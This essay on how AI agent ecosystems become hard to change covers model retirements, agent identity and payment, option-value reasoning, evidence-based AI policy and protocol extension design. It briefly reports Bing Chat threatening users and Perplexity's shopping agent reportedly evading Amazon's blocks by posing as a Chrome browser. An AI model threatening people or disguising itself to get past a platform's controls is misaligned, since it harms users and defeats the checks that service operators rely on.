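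Many of these applications may not have broken. Two people who checked a sample of the changes classed 40 per cent of the genuine late moves as repairs to a working service, and 45 per cent as planned changes with no mention of a fault. Some failures were also hard to see. In one application, a feature that identified breeds answered "Golden Retriever" every time because the code turned the error message into a normal answer. A purchasing agent with a similar fault might recommend the same supplier every day, and the response time would include the time before anyone suspected a fault.

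Longer notice seems to make late moves less common. Anthropic gave 60 to 114 days' notice, and 89 per cent of the moves away from its models came late. OpenAI gave a full year before closing its Assistants API, a service for building agents, and only 13 per cent came late. Kim estimates from all the retirements at OpenAI and Anthropic that multiplying the notice period by about 2.7 cuts the odds of a late move by roughly three quarters. At that rate, giving 160 days' notice instead of 60 would lower the share of late moves from 90 per cent to about 70.

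However, much of this pattern depends on the Assistants API. For four OpenAI retirements with about six months' notice, the uncorrected late share ranged from 59 to 97 per cent, hardly better than Anthropic's results with two months' notice. Developers may also have planned more carefully for leaving the Assistants API because it meant rewriting code instead of changing a name.

The usual precautions made little difference to timing. Some applications used an abstraction layer, code that lets a program call different models through the same interface. Their changes were small, but 70 per cent still came late. Projects that had been through an earlier model retirement were late just as often, although they caught up sooner. In 94 per cent of cases, the developers had written the model's name directly into the program, so someone had to find and edit it.

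The changes were usually small. The median change added 6 lines to an application that only sent prompts, 63 to one that used tools or agents, and nearly 700 to one built on a model that its developers had trained further. An AI coding assistant had helped with 43 per cent of the changes that Kim matched to a retirement. Kim draws no conclusion from that figure, but it fits the evidence from MCP. Many developers had an AI assistant and little to change, and still made the change late. Kim's method misses projects that moved quietly in advance and projects that nobody repaired, so the true share of late moves could be higher or lower.

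Where developers named the model they moved to, only 8 per cent of moves were to another provider, and developers whose application had failed were no more likely to leave. Zhang, Zhang and Xu (2026), in *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital*, seem to find the opposite. They studied OpenRouter, a marketplace where buyers switch models by changing one string of text. A leading model's share of revenue there halved within twelve weeks of its launch period, and newer models from rival companies took four fifths of what it lost.

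The two results can be reconciled. A typical leading model's share fell by 96 per cent in a year, but spending on OpenRouter grew about twelvefold in the same time, so the revenue of a typical model still on sale barely changed. Many of the old uses may therefore have stayed where they were while new ones went elsewhere. The rate of decline also varied by task, with a model's share halving in nine weeks in programming but not declining in translation. OpenRouter attracts buyers who want to be able to switch, and Zhang and colleagues expect large companies with tested systems to move more slowly. A manufacturer that has spent months testing its purchasing agent probably resembles those companies more.

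A developer loses control of a model by publishing its weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, because anyone with a copy can keep running it indefinitely. If someone discovers that the model accepts forged purchase orders, the developer can publish a better one but cannot withdraw the old one, so some mistakes will stay in use. Open weights also protect users, because no provider can shut down a model that a manufacturer runs on its own computers. Marro and Torr regard open models and open agent software as the best defence against capture by a vendor.

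Models are also harder to replace inside machines. Morabito and Tatipamula (2026), in *The Internet of Physical AI Agents*, point out that models and the software around them change within days or weeks, while robots, vehicles and medical devices stay in service for years and may need new certification after an update. They warn of "agentic ossification", in which early choices about identity, safety or model interfaces become fixed before anyone understands their consequences. They offer no measurements for agents, but the difference in lifetimes is real. A pump factory can change its purchasing agent in a week, but a robot on its assembly line might keep the same model interface for as long as it is in service.

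### Identity, registries and payment

An agent can translate a credential from one format to another, but a supplier needs a contract before it will accept the credential as authority to spend. The contract has to specify who pays if the credential is false. Once companies have signed such contracts, changing the credential means renegotiating them, perhaps with insurers and banks involved.

In the first big dispute over agents' authority, Amazon sued Perplexity in November 2025. Perplexity is an AI company whose Comet browser includes an agent that buys things on Amazon for its users. According to Chaffer's *On the Institutional Origins of the Agentic Web*, Amazon alleged that the agent evaded its blocks by posing as an ordinary Chrome browser and exposed customers to attack. Perplexity answered that the agent was acting with the customer's authority.

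Supporters of platform control can point to real security problems and a platform's need to know who is using its service. Chaffer accepts that agents must identify themselves, but wants them to use credentials that work everywhere and that no single platform controls. He proposes that the user decide on whose behalf an agent acts, and that the platform decide where it may act.

Pattison, Boulos and colleagues (2026) propose further limits on platforms in *The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure*. They argue that anyone entitled to use a service should normally be able to send an authorised agent instead. Platforms would have to disclose how they treat agents, and could restrict agents only to prevent concrete harm, using the least restrictive means available.

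American law currently gives platforms more power than that. Companies can forbid automated access in their terms of service and invoke a computer-misuse law against anyone who gets around their technical barriers. According to Pattison and colleagues, the court in the Amazon case issued a preliminary injunction that moved towards requiring permission from both the user and the platform. This limits Marro and Torr's argument that closed interfaces are no longer an effective barrier. An agent may be able to use any website that a person can, but a manufacturer will hesitate to buy its pumps through an agent that a court could block next month.

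Platform rules and open standards differ in who can correct a mistake, which is the important difference for the Collingridge dilemma. If Amazon finds that its rules for agents let through stolen accounts, it can change them in a day. Fixing the same flaw in an open identity standard might require agreement from hundreds of companies and their lawyers. Advocates of open protocols pay too little attention to this disadvantage. But a platform has little reason to correct a rule that keeps out competitors' agents, however much the rule harms buyers. Chaffer's division of authority looks like the better compromise, because platforms could still tighten their admission rules quickly while users kept a credential that worked elsewhere.

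Chaffer also describes proposals for "Know Your Agent" rules, modelled on the checks that banks make on their customers. Under these rules, each agent would have an identifier, a link to the person or company behind it, a statement of what it may do and a record of what it did. These parts would probably become entrenched at different speeds. A company can replace an agent's identifier much as it would a password. The statement of what an agent may do is harder to replace, because the supplier relied on it when shipping the pumps and a court may later have to interpret it.

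Registries are easier to leave, at least for now. Chaffer warns that if agents' identity and reputation depend on a few central registries, the people who run those registries will decide which agents can operate. A2A reduces this danger by having suppliers host agent cards on their own domains. That protection would disappear if banks or large buyers began refusing agents that a particular registry had not approved.

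Several powerful companies are competing over how agents pay. Mastercard has proposed a token that makes an agent's purchases traceable, and Visa has proposed a protocol for trusted agents that would work with Coinbase's x402. This competition keeps choices open, and so few merchants are taking part that nobody has measured how hard an agent payment scheme is to replace. The best reason to expect difficulty is that a scheme has to settle who bears the loss when an agent buys the wrong thing, and merchants and banks will build prices, fraud checks and dispute procedures around that rule.

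### People and organisations

A manufacturer whose AI purchasing agents fail can go back to human buyers only if it still employs some. In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Kulveit and colleagues argue that economies and governments serve people's interests partly because they depend on people's work and cooperation. As AI takes over that work, people lose some of their influence, even if no AI tries to seize power. The argument concerns whole societies, but a buyer who objects to what a company's agents are doing can also lose influence once the company no longer needs human buyers.

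Catalini and colleagues use a theoretical model to describe two ways expertise could disappear. In the "Missing Junior Loop", a company gives agents the routine work that junior staff learn from, so it later has fewer people able to check the agents. In the "Codifier's Curse", experienced staff turn what they know into training data for the systems that replace them. Both ideas would take years to confirm.

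Doctors who use AI to spot growths during colonoscopies may become worse at finding them without it. In 2025, Budzyń and colleagues reported in *The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology* on doctors at four Polish centres that had introduced such AI. In examinations done without AI, the share in which doctors found at least one growth fell from 28.4 per cent before its introduction to 22.4 per cent afterwards. The study compared only a few months before and after, and something else may have changed in that time. If the AI was the cause, these experienced doctors lost skill surprisingly quickly.

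McClure (2026), in *The game reverse engineering community is the latest casualty of AI*, reports that some communities that decompile video games have given up altogether. Their members presumably still know how to decompile a game, but they no longer have the organisation through which they worked together. If someone later needed work that AI couldn't do, they would first have to bring the volunteers back together. A hospital or a port could lose its manual procedures in the same way, and much more depends on those than on old video games.

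A company can also come to depend on agents without its staff losing any skills. Suppose a factory's ten buyers place 400 orders a day, 40 each. AI purchasing agents then make small orders almost free, so the factory cuts its stock, sells its warehouse and starts placing 4,000 orders a day. To go back to human buyers, it would need 100 of them, or a warehouse to replace the one it sold. This resembles Collingridge's hedging circle, because buying the agents created some of the company's need for them.

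AI can help with retraining by simulating the work. Catalini and colleagues expect simulated practice to shorten the time people need to master a job, so a manufacturer could let new buyers negotiate with a simulated supplier before they spend real money. It could also have its staff place some real orders themselves to maintain their skills and the records they need. A second provider's agent is a cheaper fallback, and Marro and Torr expect companies to switch providers automatically when one fails. But both agents may miss the same problems, so the company would still need someone who could notice when both were wrong.

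This layer affects all the others, because people have to notice a bad identity check, a mistranslated field or a model that always picks the same supplier. When a skilled buyer leaves, mistakes in other layers can take longer to address. Agents' skill at rewriting code helps little if nobody knows the code is wrong.

The table rates each layer. The ratings are rough judgments, and those for registries, identity and payment rest more on argument than on measurement.

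| Layer | How fast it hardens | What loosens it | Who could loosen it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code with one owner | Slowly, if a computer can check the result | Agents that rewrite and test it | The owner |
| Shared message formats | Within months of wide use | Translation, although it may prolong the old version | Maintainers, together with the owners of servers and clients |
| Hosted models | Within months for customers, very little for the provider | Longer notice, and less tuning to one model | The provider |
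| Released weights | On the day of release | A replacement that users choose to adopt | Each user |
| Models inside machines | When the machine enters service | Updates that do not require new certification | Manufacturers and certifying bodies |
| Registries | Slowly, unless banks or large buyers insist on one | Agent cards on suppliers' own domains | Registry operators, and the companies that rely on them |
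| Identity and payment | Slowly now, quickly once contracts depend on them | Credentials that work on every platform, and agreed rules on losses | Payment companies, platforms, courts and legislators |
| People and organisations | Skills within months, staff and procedures over years | Regular practice and spare staff | Employers |

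## Deciding whether to act now, wait, or pay to keep the choice open

Companies have not yet settled how an AI agent should prove whom it acts for, and their choice will probably become hard to change soon after contracts depend on it. A2A's maintainers could require an identity scheme now, or wait until they have learned from frauds and disputes what it should contain. They could also take a small step now that makes a later change easier. Whether that step is worthwhile depends on its option value, the value of keeping a choice open until people know more.

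### Where option value comes from

The idea comes from environmental economics. In *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974), Arrow and Fisher considered whether to develop a wilderness when nobody can restore it afterwards and its value is uncertain. They showed that preserving it is worth more than it first appears, because people may learn its true value in the meantime. Claude Henry published a similar result the same year and called it the irreversibility effect.

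An invented example shows where the extra value comes from. Suppose a dam would be worth 2 more than an untouched valley over the next ten years. After that, it will be worth either 10 more or 10 less, with equal chances, and by then people will know which. A planner who ignores the coming information expects to gain 2 by building now and nothing by waiting, so they build. But waiting lets the planner build only if the dam turns out to be worth more, which gives an expected gain of 0.5 × 10 = 5, or 3 more than building now.

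*On option values in environmental and resource economics* (Traeger, 2014) explains that economists use "option value" for both of the last two numbers. The 5 is the quasi-option value, what the planner gains from learning, provided the valley is left as it is. The 3 is the net value of waiting, after subtracting the dam income the planner gives up.

The OECD lists three conditions for a quasi-option value: uncertainty, an irreversible step and a chance to learn more. If the dam could be removed at no cost, the planner should build it at once and remove it if it turned out badly. If the planner had no chance to learn more, waiting would gain nothing. Even when all three conditions hold, building now can be better, as it would be if the dam earned 6 in the first ten years instead of 2.

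Henry, Arrow and Fisher proved their result for all-or-nothing choices and for benefits that rise in proportion to the amount developed. *The Irreversibility Effect Revisited* argues that the result holds more widely than economists generally recognise, but that it fails when people are very unwilling to accept less in one period in return for more in another.

This is harder to apply to agent identity, because acting and waiting are both partly irreversible. The OECD notes that a policy's costs can be irreversible too, as with fishing boats that can't be converted to another use. If A2A's maintainers require an identity scheme, thousands of suppliers will write software and sign contracts around it, and most of that work will be wasted if the scheme is wrong. If the maintainers require nothing, companies will build private workarounds like Eon's, which they will have to undo later. Option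 value therefore favours whichever step leaves later corrections easiest, which won't always be waiting.

### Two models of how fast to adopt

Economists have applied the same reasoning to AI and reached opposite conclusions, mainly because they disagree about how people learn of harm.

Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, imagine an economy with many sectors, each of which can switch from an old technology to a new one that improves faster. The new technology may turn out to have disastrous uses. If it does, the damage will be greater the more powerful the technology has become, and some of the sectors that switched will be unable to switch back. Nobody knows whether a disaster is coming, but each year without one makes it less likely. If μ₀ is the initial probability and a disaster, if there is one, arrives at a rate λ per year, the probability after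 t quiet years is:

μ(t) = μ₀e^(−λt) / (μ₀e^(−λt) + 1 − μ₀)

Acemoglu and Lensman assume a 20 per cent probability that the new technology can cause a disaster, and that the disaster would then take 20 years to arrive on average (λ = 0.05). The probability falls to 8.4 per cent after 20 years without a disaster and to 3.3 per cent after 40. They also assume that damage would be one to five times a sector's output and that half the sectors would be unable to return to the old technology. If the old technology improves by 2 per cent a year and the new one by 2.6 per cent, the best plan takes about 40 years to bring the new technology into every sector. It takes almost 60 years if the new one improves by 3.8 per cent a year.

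Adoption of a faster-improving technology should start sooner but take longer to finish. By the same formula, the first sector should switch after about 9 years with the faster technology and 18 with the slower one. Adoption should then spread more slowly because the faster technology does more damage if it goes wrong, and because its benefits keep growing, so a short delay loses little of their total value.

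The estimate of decades depends heavily on the assumption that a disaster would typically take 20 years to arrive. If one typically arrived within 2 years and the other numbers stayed the same, the slower technology could reach every sector in 11 to 12 years. Software that gets thousands of new users a month probably reveals many of its faults within 2 years, so the model is a poor guide to how many years agents should take to spread. It is more useful for showing that adoption should speed up as confidence grows.

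Acemoglu and Lensman also assume in their model that learning about a technology takes time but doesn't require anyone to adopt it. They defend this by arguing that people can gradually recognise many misuses before a technology is widespread. They acknowledge that early adoption might help people learn, but leave that to future work.

*How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption* (Gans, 2024) bases a two-period model on that possibility. A planner chooses what share of the economy will use AI in the first period. If AI is harmful, the chance of finding out by the second period equals that share, so it rises from zero with no adoption to 100% with full adoption.

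Let b be the benefit of full adoption in each period, d the damage if AI is harmful, μ the probability that it is, and δ the weight the planner gives to the second period. If the planner can withdraw AI after finding harm, full adoption at the start is worth:

b − μd + δ(1 − μ)b

With invented values of 1 for b, 3 for d, 0.9 for δ and 35 per cent for μ, the first period brings an expected loss of 0.05. A planner who could learn nothing would therefore never adopt. But there is a 65 per cent chance that AI is harmless, in which case the planner keeps it for a second period. That is worth 0.585, so full adoption is worth 0.535 overall. Trying the technology remains worthwhile until the probability of harm reaches (1 + δ)b / (d + δb), or about 49 per cent. (Gans's January 2024 draft has a minus sign in the denominator, which does not follow from the formula above.)

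With these values, a planner who cannot withdraw AI should first adopt it in 46 per cent of the economy. At a 30 per cent probability of harm, a planner who could learn nothing would adopt it everywhere, while one who learns from use should start with 59 per cent. In this case, the chance to learn leads a pessimistic planner to adopt more at first and an optimistic one to adopt less.

| How people learn of harm | If they can undo adoption | If they cannot undo it |
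|---|---|---|
| From real use | Adopt faster | An optimist should slow down, and a mild pessimist should speed up |
| From tests or the passing of time | No change | An optimist should slow down, and a pessimist should change nothing |

The table shows how the chance to learn changes the best rate of adoption in Gans's model. An optimist here is someone who expects AI to do more good than harm on average.

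Developers of agent ecosystems can learn some things from tests and others only from real use. An engineer can find a missing login before any real trade takes place, and researchers found in a simulation that agents crowded onto one road. Over several months, suppliers' agents may also learn to exploit purchasing agents, which will be harder to reproduce in a laboratory. Gans expects laboratory tests to miss such effects because people change their behaviour in response to a new technology, and agents can too.

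Companies can often separate the reversible parts of adoption from the irreversible ones. A manufacturer could let agents place a tenth of its pump orders now, since it can stop them the same day, but wait several years before selling the warehouse that would let it operate without agents. Project Syndicate's *The Right Way to Regulate AI*, which sets out Gans's argument for general readers, recommends small-scale experiments while people can still limit the damage.

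Both models assume that someone controls the rate of adoption. A company can control it for its own orders, and a regulator might for payments, but nobody decided how fast MCP would spread. Acemoglu and Lensman show that companies adopt too quickly if they bear only part of the damage. One remedy the paper considers is a government tax on use of the technology, ideally at a different rate in each sector. The other is a regulatory sandbox, in which low-damage sectors choose freely whether to adopt and the others wait until a fixed date.

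Gans's paper appeared in a journal in 2025 with the same conclusion as the draft. In a later model, Gans found that rules applied after harm occurs, particularly liability, do better than advance restrictions in many scenarios. For agents, liability would work only if victims could find out who is liable. A supplier that ships 400 pumps to an impostor cannot sue a company it cannot identify, so relying on liability is a reason to prepare for some form of agent identity.

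### An invented decision about agent identity

Suppose A2A's maintainers are choosing among three courses, and count all costs to everyone in millions of dollars. All the numbers here are invented.

Requiring an identity scheme now costs 10. The scheme has a 40 per cent chance of being the wrong one, and replacing it would cost 40. If the maintainers wait, there is a 30 per cent chance that false identities cause serious harm. Companies would then pay 60 to retrofit a scheme, on top of 20 in damage. Reserving a place for identity in every message, without yet saying what goes there, costs 3. The chance of harm remains 30 per cent, but the retrofit would cost 20, and the damage would be 10 because companies could respond sooner.

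| Course | If later change is costly | Expected cost | If later change is cheap | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Require identity now | 10 + 0.4 × 40 | 26 | 10 + 0.4 × 15 | 16 |
| Wait | 0.3 × (60 + 20) | 24 | 0.3 × (15 + 5) | 6 |
| Reserve a place | 3 + 0.3 × (20 + 10) | 12 | 3 + 0.3 × (10 + 5) | 7.5 |

If later change is costly, reserving a place is by far the best option. Its expected cost is 9 before adding the initial cost of 3, compared with 24 for waiting, so the maintainers should be willing to pay up to 15 to reserve a place. If later change is cheap, waiting has the lowest expected cost, by 1.5.

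The comparison between waiting and reserving comes down to one rule. Reserving is better when:

chance of harm × saving if harm occurs > cost of reserving

When change is costly, the reserved place cuts the total from 80 to 30, a saving of 50. When change is cheap, it saves only 5. With a 30 per cent chance of harm and a cost of 3, it has to save at least 10 to break even. Changes to the other inputs can also reverse the answer, but most of them would have to be large.

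| Input, with later change costly | Value used | What would change the best course |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of harm | 30% | Below 6%, wait. Above about 77%, require identity now. |
| Chance that the scheme is wrong | 40% | Below 5%, require identity now. |
| Cost of reserving a place | 3 | Above 15, wait. |
| Saving if harm occurs | 50 | Below 10, wait. |
| Chance that the reserved place proves useless | 0% | Above 80%, wait. |

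The last row matters because engineers who reserve a place today may get its size or position wrong, and companies would then have to do the whole retrofit anyway. Even if the chance of that were 50%, the expected cost of reserving would be 19.5, less than that of waiting.

When change is easy, the maintainers should reserve a place only if the chance of harm is above 60 per cent or they can do it for less than 1.5. They should require identity immediately only if the chance of harm is at least about 87 per cent.

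The decision therefore depends on how much later changes will cost. AI agents have made it much cheaper to rewrite code that one owner controls, which taken alone favors the right-hand side of the table. But MCP's server owners still did not move quickly to the July version, and a change to identity may also require companies to renegotiate contracts. If all the later costs fell in proportion, the retrofit cost would have to drop from 60 to below 12 for waiting to be the better choice. Faster coding alone seems unlikely to reduce costs that much for a scheme that hundreds of companies share. For an identity field used only inside one company, waiting is probably right.

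The calculation leaves out the possibility that a wrong scheme fails to stop the harm, which would add 0.4 × 0.3 × 20 = 2.4 to the cost of acting now if the two probabilities are independent. It also leaves out a possible benefit of acting now, since people might learn from the first scheme what a better one needs, much as they learn from early adoption in Gans's model. A trial among a few pairs of companies could provide most of that benefit without forcing the scheme on everyone.

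The maintainers would do much of the work of reserving the place, while suppliers and their customers would receive most of the saving. A step with a large option value for everyone may therefore never happen unless the companies that expect to benefit assign some of their own engineers to it.

### Deciding without the probabilities

Collingridge would have rejected the 30 and 40 per cent figures, because he thought that people deciding under ignorance cannot assign probabilities. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make a similar objection to estimates of the risk from artificial general intelligence (AI with broadly human-level abilities), because there are no past data to check them against. The objection is weaker for a purchasing agent that impersonates a customer, because banks and payment companies have long experience of impersonation, although they don't know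 how far that experience applies to agents.

Someone who refuses to use probabilities can still compare the worst outcomes. Requiring identity now costs 10 if the scheme is right and 50 if it is wrong. Waiting costs nothing if no harm occurs and 80 if it does, while reserving a place costs 3 or 33. Reserving therefore has the lowest worst-case cost. This is also true when change is cheap, at 18 compared with 20 for waiting and 25 for acting now, although waiting then has a lower expected cost than reserving.

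This rule is too cautious to use everywhere. If engineers reserved places for twenty imagined harms at 3 each, they would spend 60 and clutter the protocol with fields that nobody uses. The rule also requires a list of harms and the cost of each, and Collingridge doubted that people could supply those either. For example, a place for identity would not help if the main problem turned out to be thousands of agents avoiding the same supplier.

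Break-even points are more useful because the maintainers do not have to know whether the chance of harm is 20 or 40 per cent. Reserving a place is best anywhere between about 6 and 77 per cent, so they need only decide whether the chance is above the lower figure. Arguing about the exact probability is a waste of time when the answer stays the same over such a wide range. But nobody should have much confidence in an answer that would change if the probability moved from 28 to 32 per cent.

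People can also still compare how hard different decisions would be to correct. Engineers can judge that adding data to an existing place will break fewer programs than changing the format of every message, even before they know what the data will be. This is close to Collingridge's own test, which ranks decisions by how easily people could correct them. For harms that nobody has thought of, more general precautions are better, such as a spending limit on each agent or a way for a marketplace to suspend all orders. These limit the damage from many faults, including false identities and crowding.

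### Whether to demand evidence before making rules

Governments face a similar choice, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) calls the "evidence dilemma". AI's abilities improve quickly, while evidence about its risks is slow to emerge and hard to assess. Policymakers who act too early may entrench measures that do not work, and those who wait for conclusive evidence may leave people exposed to serious harm. More than 100 experts contributed to the report, which recommends no particular policies.

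Collingridge worried mainly about technologies becoming entrenched, whereas the evidence dilemma also covers entrenched rules. Some governments, for example, require extra precautions for AI models trained with more than a set amount of computing power. Developers have since found ways to make a model more capable by giving it more computing power while it answers a question. Bengio and colleagues warn that this may make the thresholds less effective. A rule that named today's identity scheme for agents could become outdated in the same way.

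Several politicians, investors and researchers want governments to demand strong evidence before acting. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) argues against this view and collects examples of it. When California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed the AI safety bill SB 1047 in 2024, he argued that regulation must rest on empirical evidence. The investor Martin Casado wanted governments to keep the existing rules until people understood what risks AI adds to those of other software. Seventeen researchers led by Rishi Bommasani of Stanford University took a narrower position that year, asking for a high standard of evidence where a policy was "highly committal".

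The researchers' position fits well with option value, since a rule should need more evidence if it is hard to undo. Casper and colleagues partly agree, accepting that limited knowledge can be a reason to postpone what they call substantive regulation, which restricts what developers may do with AI. But they think it is also a reason to introduce process regulation, which governs how developers work and can require them to document and report what they find. In food safety, banning an ingredient is substantive regulation, and requiring nutrition labels is process regulation.

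Casper and colleagues mainly argue that the available evidence is biased, so waiting for more may not correct the bias. Companies choose what to disclose. After Microsoft's Bing Chat threatened some users in 2023, for example, the company fixed the problem without publishing a report on the causes. Subtle effects on society are also harder to measure than a model's test scores, and much AI research comes from companies that regulation would affect. Casper and colleagues add that five of the seventeen researchers had business affiliations that their article did not disclose. According to a note added in October 2024, which gave no names, several had unlisted affiliations.

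Casper and colleagues also compare today's demands for evidence with those that the tobacco and fossil fuel industries used to delay regulation for decades. The comparison is a good reason to ask who benefits from delay, but it does not show that a particular demand for evidence is wrong, because people who benefit from delay can still be right that a proposed rule would not work.

Their more telling example is the space shuttle Challenger, which had flown nine times without disaster before it exploded in 1986. That record helped lead engineers to neglect warnings. In the models of Gans and of Acemoglu and Lensman, a period without visible harm makes people more confident. How much more confident they should be depends on whether anyone would have noticed the harm.

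Waiting has much more option value when somebody has a duty to report problems. Suppose people think there is a 30 per cent chance that false agent identities are already a serious problem. If such a problem would have an 80 per cent chance of coming to light within a year, a year in which none does lowers their estimate to about 8 per cent. If the chance of discovery is only 10 per cent because companies settle disputes privately, the same year lowers their estimate to about 28 per cent, so they learn almost nothing by waiting.

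Casper and colleagues list fifteen measures that would produce evidence, including registration of the most advanced AI systems, outside risk assessments, whistleblower protection and incident reporting. They answer the objection that these would burden developers by noting that the largest companies have already promised many of them. This answer is less reassuring for agent ecosystems, where a single hobbyist may own a tool server that many agents use. A duty to report could fall instead on marketplaces, payment companies and large registries, since they see many transactions and have staff to write the reports.

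The two sides have moved closer together, at least among researchers. Bommasani, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *Advancing science- and evidence-based AI policy*, argue that policy should help generate evidence as well as follow it, and that disagreement among experts is a reason to speed up that work. Stanford HAI's *Top Scholars Call for Evidence-Based Approach to AI Policy* adds that policymakers should help scientists form a consensus, including on what remains uncertain. Both sides now want governments to collect more information, but they still differ over how much evidence is needed before adopting rules that restrict companies.

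More information can also be misused. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (2026), a study of the evidence that the public and companies submit to American regulators, describes the danger of "information capture", in which regulated companies gain control over a decision by submitting so much technical material that officials depend on them to interpret it. For agents, a short standard report would help prevent this. It could list how many disputes arose over an agent's authority, how much money was at stake and how long each took to settle.

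Winter and Bullock, in *Radical Optionality*, go further and argue that governments should build the capacity to regulate AI now, before they know which rules they will need. They consider the case overwhelmingly strong for anyone who believes transformative AI is possible. Their argument relies on very high stakes, so it does not show that every agent protocol needs a regulator. But officials who understand how agents pay each other would be useful under almost any later rule, and training them does not commit anyone to a particular identity scheme.

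Reporting and identity also depend on each other. A marketplace can count disputed orders today, but it often cannot tell an impostor's agent from a real customer's agent that overspent, because neither carries a reliable record of whom it acts for. If the marketplace waits for evidence of impersonation before asking for such a record, it may never get that evidence. If some companies voluntarily filled in a reserved place for the record, the marketplace could compare disputes over identified and unidentified agents. The maintainers could decide in advance what difference would lead them to require the record from everyone.

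## Writing agent standards that can still be changed

If A2A's maintainers reserve a place for identity in every message, they will need to be sure it still works when they want to use it. The internet's designers made a similar reservation in 1981, when they set aside an eighth of all internet addresses without giving them a meaning. Engineers later found a use for half of them, but nobody has managed to use the other half, about 268 million addresses. Thomson and Pauly (2021) warn in *Long-Term Viability of Protocol Extension Mechanisms* (RFC 9170), a review for the Internet Architecture Board, that when a standard reserves values without a meaning, people may give them conflicting ones. To reclaim the unused addresses now, almost every machine along a route would have to interpret them the same way.

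A standard that leaves room for change therefore also needs to specify what everyone must support, how software recognises a new version, where others may extend it, and how old features are removed.

### A small common core

A standard should require as few features as possible, because thousands of owners may later have to change each one. The maintainers of the Model Context Protocol (MCP) learned this from "sampling", which lets a tool server request text from the client's model. To support sampling properly, a client has to obtain human approval, choose a model and guard against misuse, and few client makers built all that. The MCP proposal to deprecate sampling also covers "roots", which tells a server which folders to work in. Few clients supported roots either, and servers were free to ignore it.

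Sharma, de Vos and colleagues (2026), in *Collaborative Agentic AI Needs Interoperability Across Ecosystems*, propose a core with four parts: messages sent over HTTP (the protocol that web browsers use), a document describing how to interact with each agent, a way to remember earlier exchanges, and a way for agents to find each other. They added these parts to A2A and two other protocols with about 200 lines of code for each. In a test with two agents, the additions slowed A2A by about 1 millisecond and one of the other protocols by 3, while the model took 3.3 seconds to write a reply. So a small core can be easy to adopt, although a test with two cooperative agents provides little evidence about how it would handle fraud or disputes.

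A standard with a small core leaves gaps that companies fill in their own ways, as Eon did with the user's identity. An omission can also become as hard to change as a feature, as happened with MCP's lack of a login.

Experts also disagree about what is essential. Sharma and colleagues put sessions in their core, and *A Technical Taxonomy of LLM Agent Communication Protocols* (2026) found that all seven agent-to-agent protocols it compared keep track of sessions. But MCP's maintainers removed sessions from its core in July 2026. Five days earlier, engineers had met in Vienna under the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes many of the internet's standards, to discuss a new session layer for agents. One participant asked how the layer would work with a protocol that was about to abolish sessions, according to draft minutes from the IETF (2026).

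A workable rule is to leave a feature out of a standard if two agents can interact without it and it can be added later without breaking anything. Conversations between a person and their own agent mostly meet both conditions, and there is little need to standardise them, according to a personal essay on the IETF's blog. A login requirement does not meet the second condition, because adding one later locks out every client that lacks credentials.

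### The version in every message

Every MCP request has carried a version number since the July 2026 revision, according to mcp.directory's *MCP 2026-07-28*. This makes each message slightly longer, which hardly matters when a model takes seconds to answer.

Stating the version is most useful when old and new software mix. According to the Agentic AI Foundation, older A2A software identifies what it has received by a label called "kind", while version 1.0 drops the label and relies on which field is present. A program that checks the version first can choose the right method instead of looking for a label that is no longer there.

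A standard also needs a rule for handling messages in an unknown version, and the rule must be simple enough for careless programmers to implement correctly. The first version of SNMP, a protocol for managing network equipment, required programs to discard such messages. Old equipment did so when newer versions arrived, and Thomson and Pauly think the clear rule probably helped those versions spread.

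In TLS, the protocol that encrypts web traffic, a browser announced the highest version it supported, and the server was supposed to reply with the highest version that both could use. But many servers, and some devices between them and the browser, broke off the connection when they saw an unfamiliar version number. Because this fault did no harm until somebody announced a new version, it had spread widely by then. TLS 1.3 therefore stopped using the original version field to negotiate versions. A browser that supports TLS 1.3 puts the number for 1.2 in that field and lists the versions it really supports in a separate extension.

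A version number lets the two sides detect that they don't match, but it can't make either of them update. Its position in the message can also never change, because software has to find the version number before it knows how to read the rest. Thomson and Pauly advise authors of standards to list such permanent parts explicitly, so that programmers know everything else may change.

### Extension points

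An extension point is a place where anyone can add information that the standard does not define. Email headers are one example, and programs generally ignore headers they do not understand. Email cannot work without headers and programmers keep inventing new ones, so a program that mishandles unfamiliar headers soon fails in ordinary use.

MCP gives each extension a name based on its owner's web domain, so that two companies cannot choose the same name by accident. The client and server each list the extensions they support. A pump supplier could publish its own extension for identifying buyers, try it with three customers and drop it if it failed, without asking MCP's maintainers or affecting anyone else.

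However, nobody can count on an extension until the other side supports it. Intermediaries make this worse. In SIP, a protocol for internet calls, many of the devices that relay calls drop headers they don't recognise, so new features can't be relied on until someone updates those devices. An agent that forwards orders between a manufacturer and its suppliers could cause the same delay.

"Ignore what you do not understand" is also a dangerous rule for anything that sets a limit. Suppose an extension limits a purchasing agent to spending $5,000. A supplier whose software ignores the extension will accept an order for $50,000. Web certificates solve this problem by marking some extensions as critical, and software that doesn't recognize a critical extension must reject the whole certificate. An agent standard needs a similar mark for limits on authority, although each critical extension makes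 it harder to add features gradually.

Thomson and Pauly recommend having few extension points and using them for every purpose, rather than providing a separate one for each, because common uses then keep them working for rare ones. HTTP has several specialised extension points that are so rarely used that they may no longer work. In DNS, the internet's address book, adding a new type of record used to take years of coordination, so engineers put data for fighting forged email into a general text record instead. Eon's engineers did much the same with A2A's conversation field.

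It also helps if an exchange can continue when an extension fails. Multipath TCP, which lets a connection use several routes at once, falls back to a normal connection when something on the network blocks it, so people can turn it on wherever it works. TCP Fast Open, which speeds up the start of a connection, needed nearly every route to accept it, and the very few that rejected it were enough to prevent its deployment.

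### Using extension points so that they keep working

Engineers call a protocol ossified when software has come to depend on how people happen to use it, so changes that the standard allows no longer work in practice. Thomson and Pauly's main finding is that good design does not prevent this. Even a well-designed extension mechanism stops working if nobody uses it, because nobody notices the programs that handle it wrongly.

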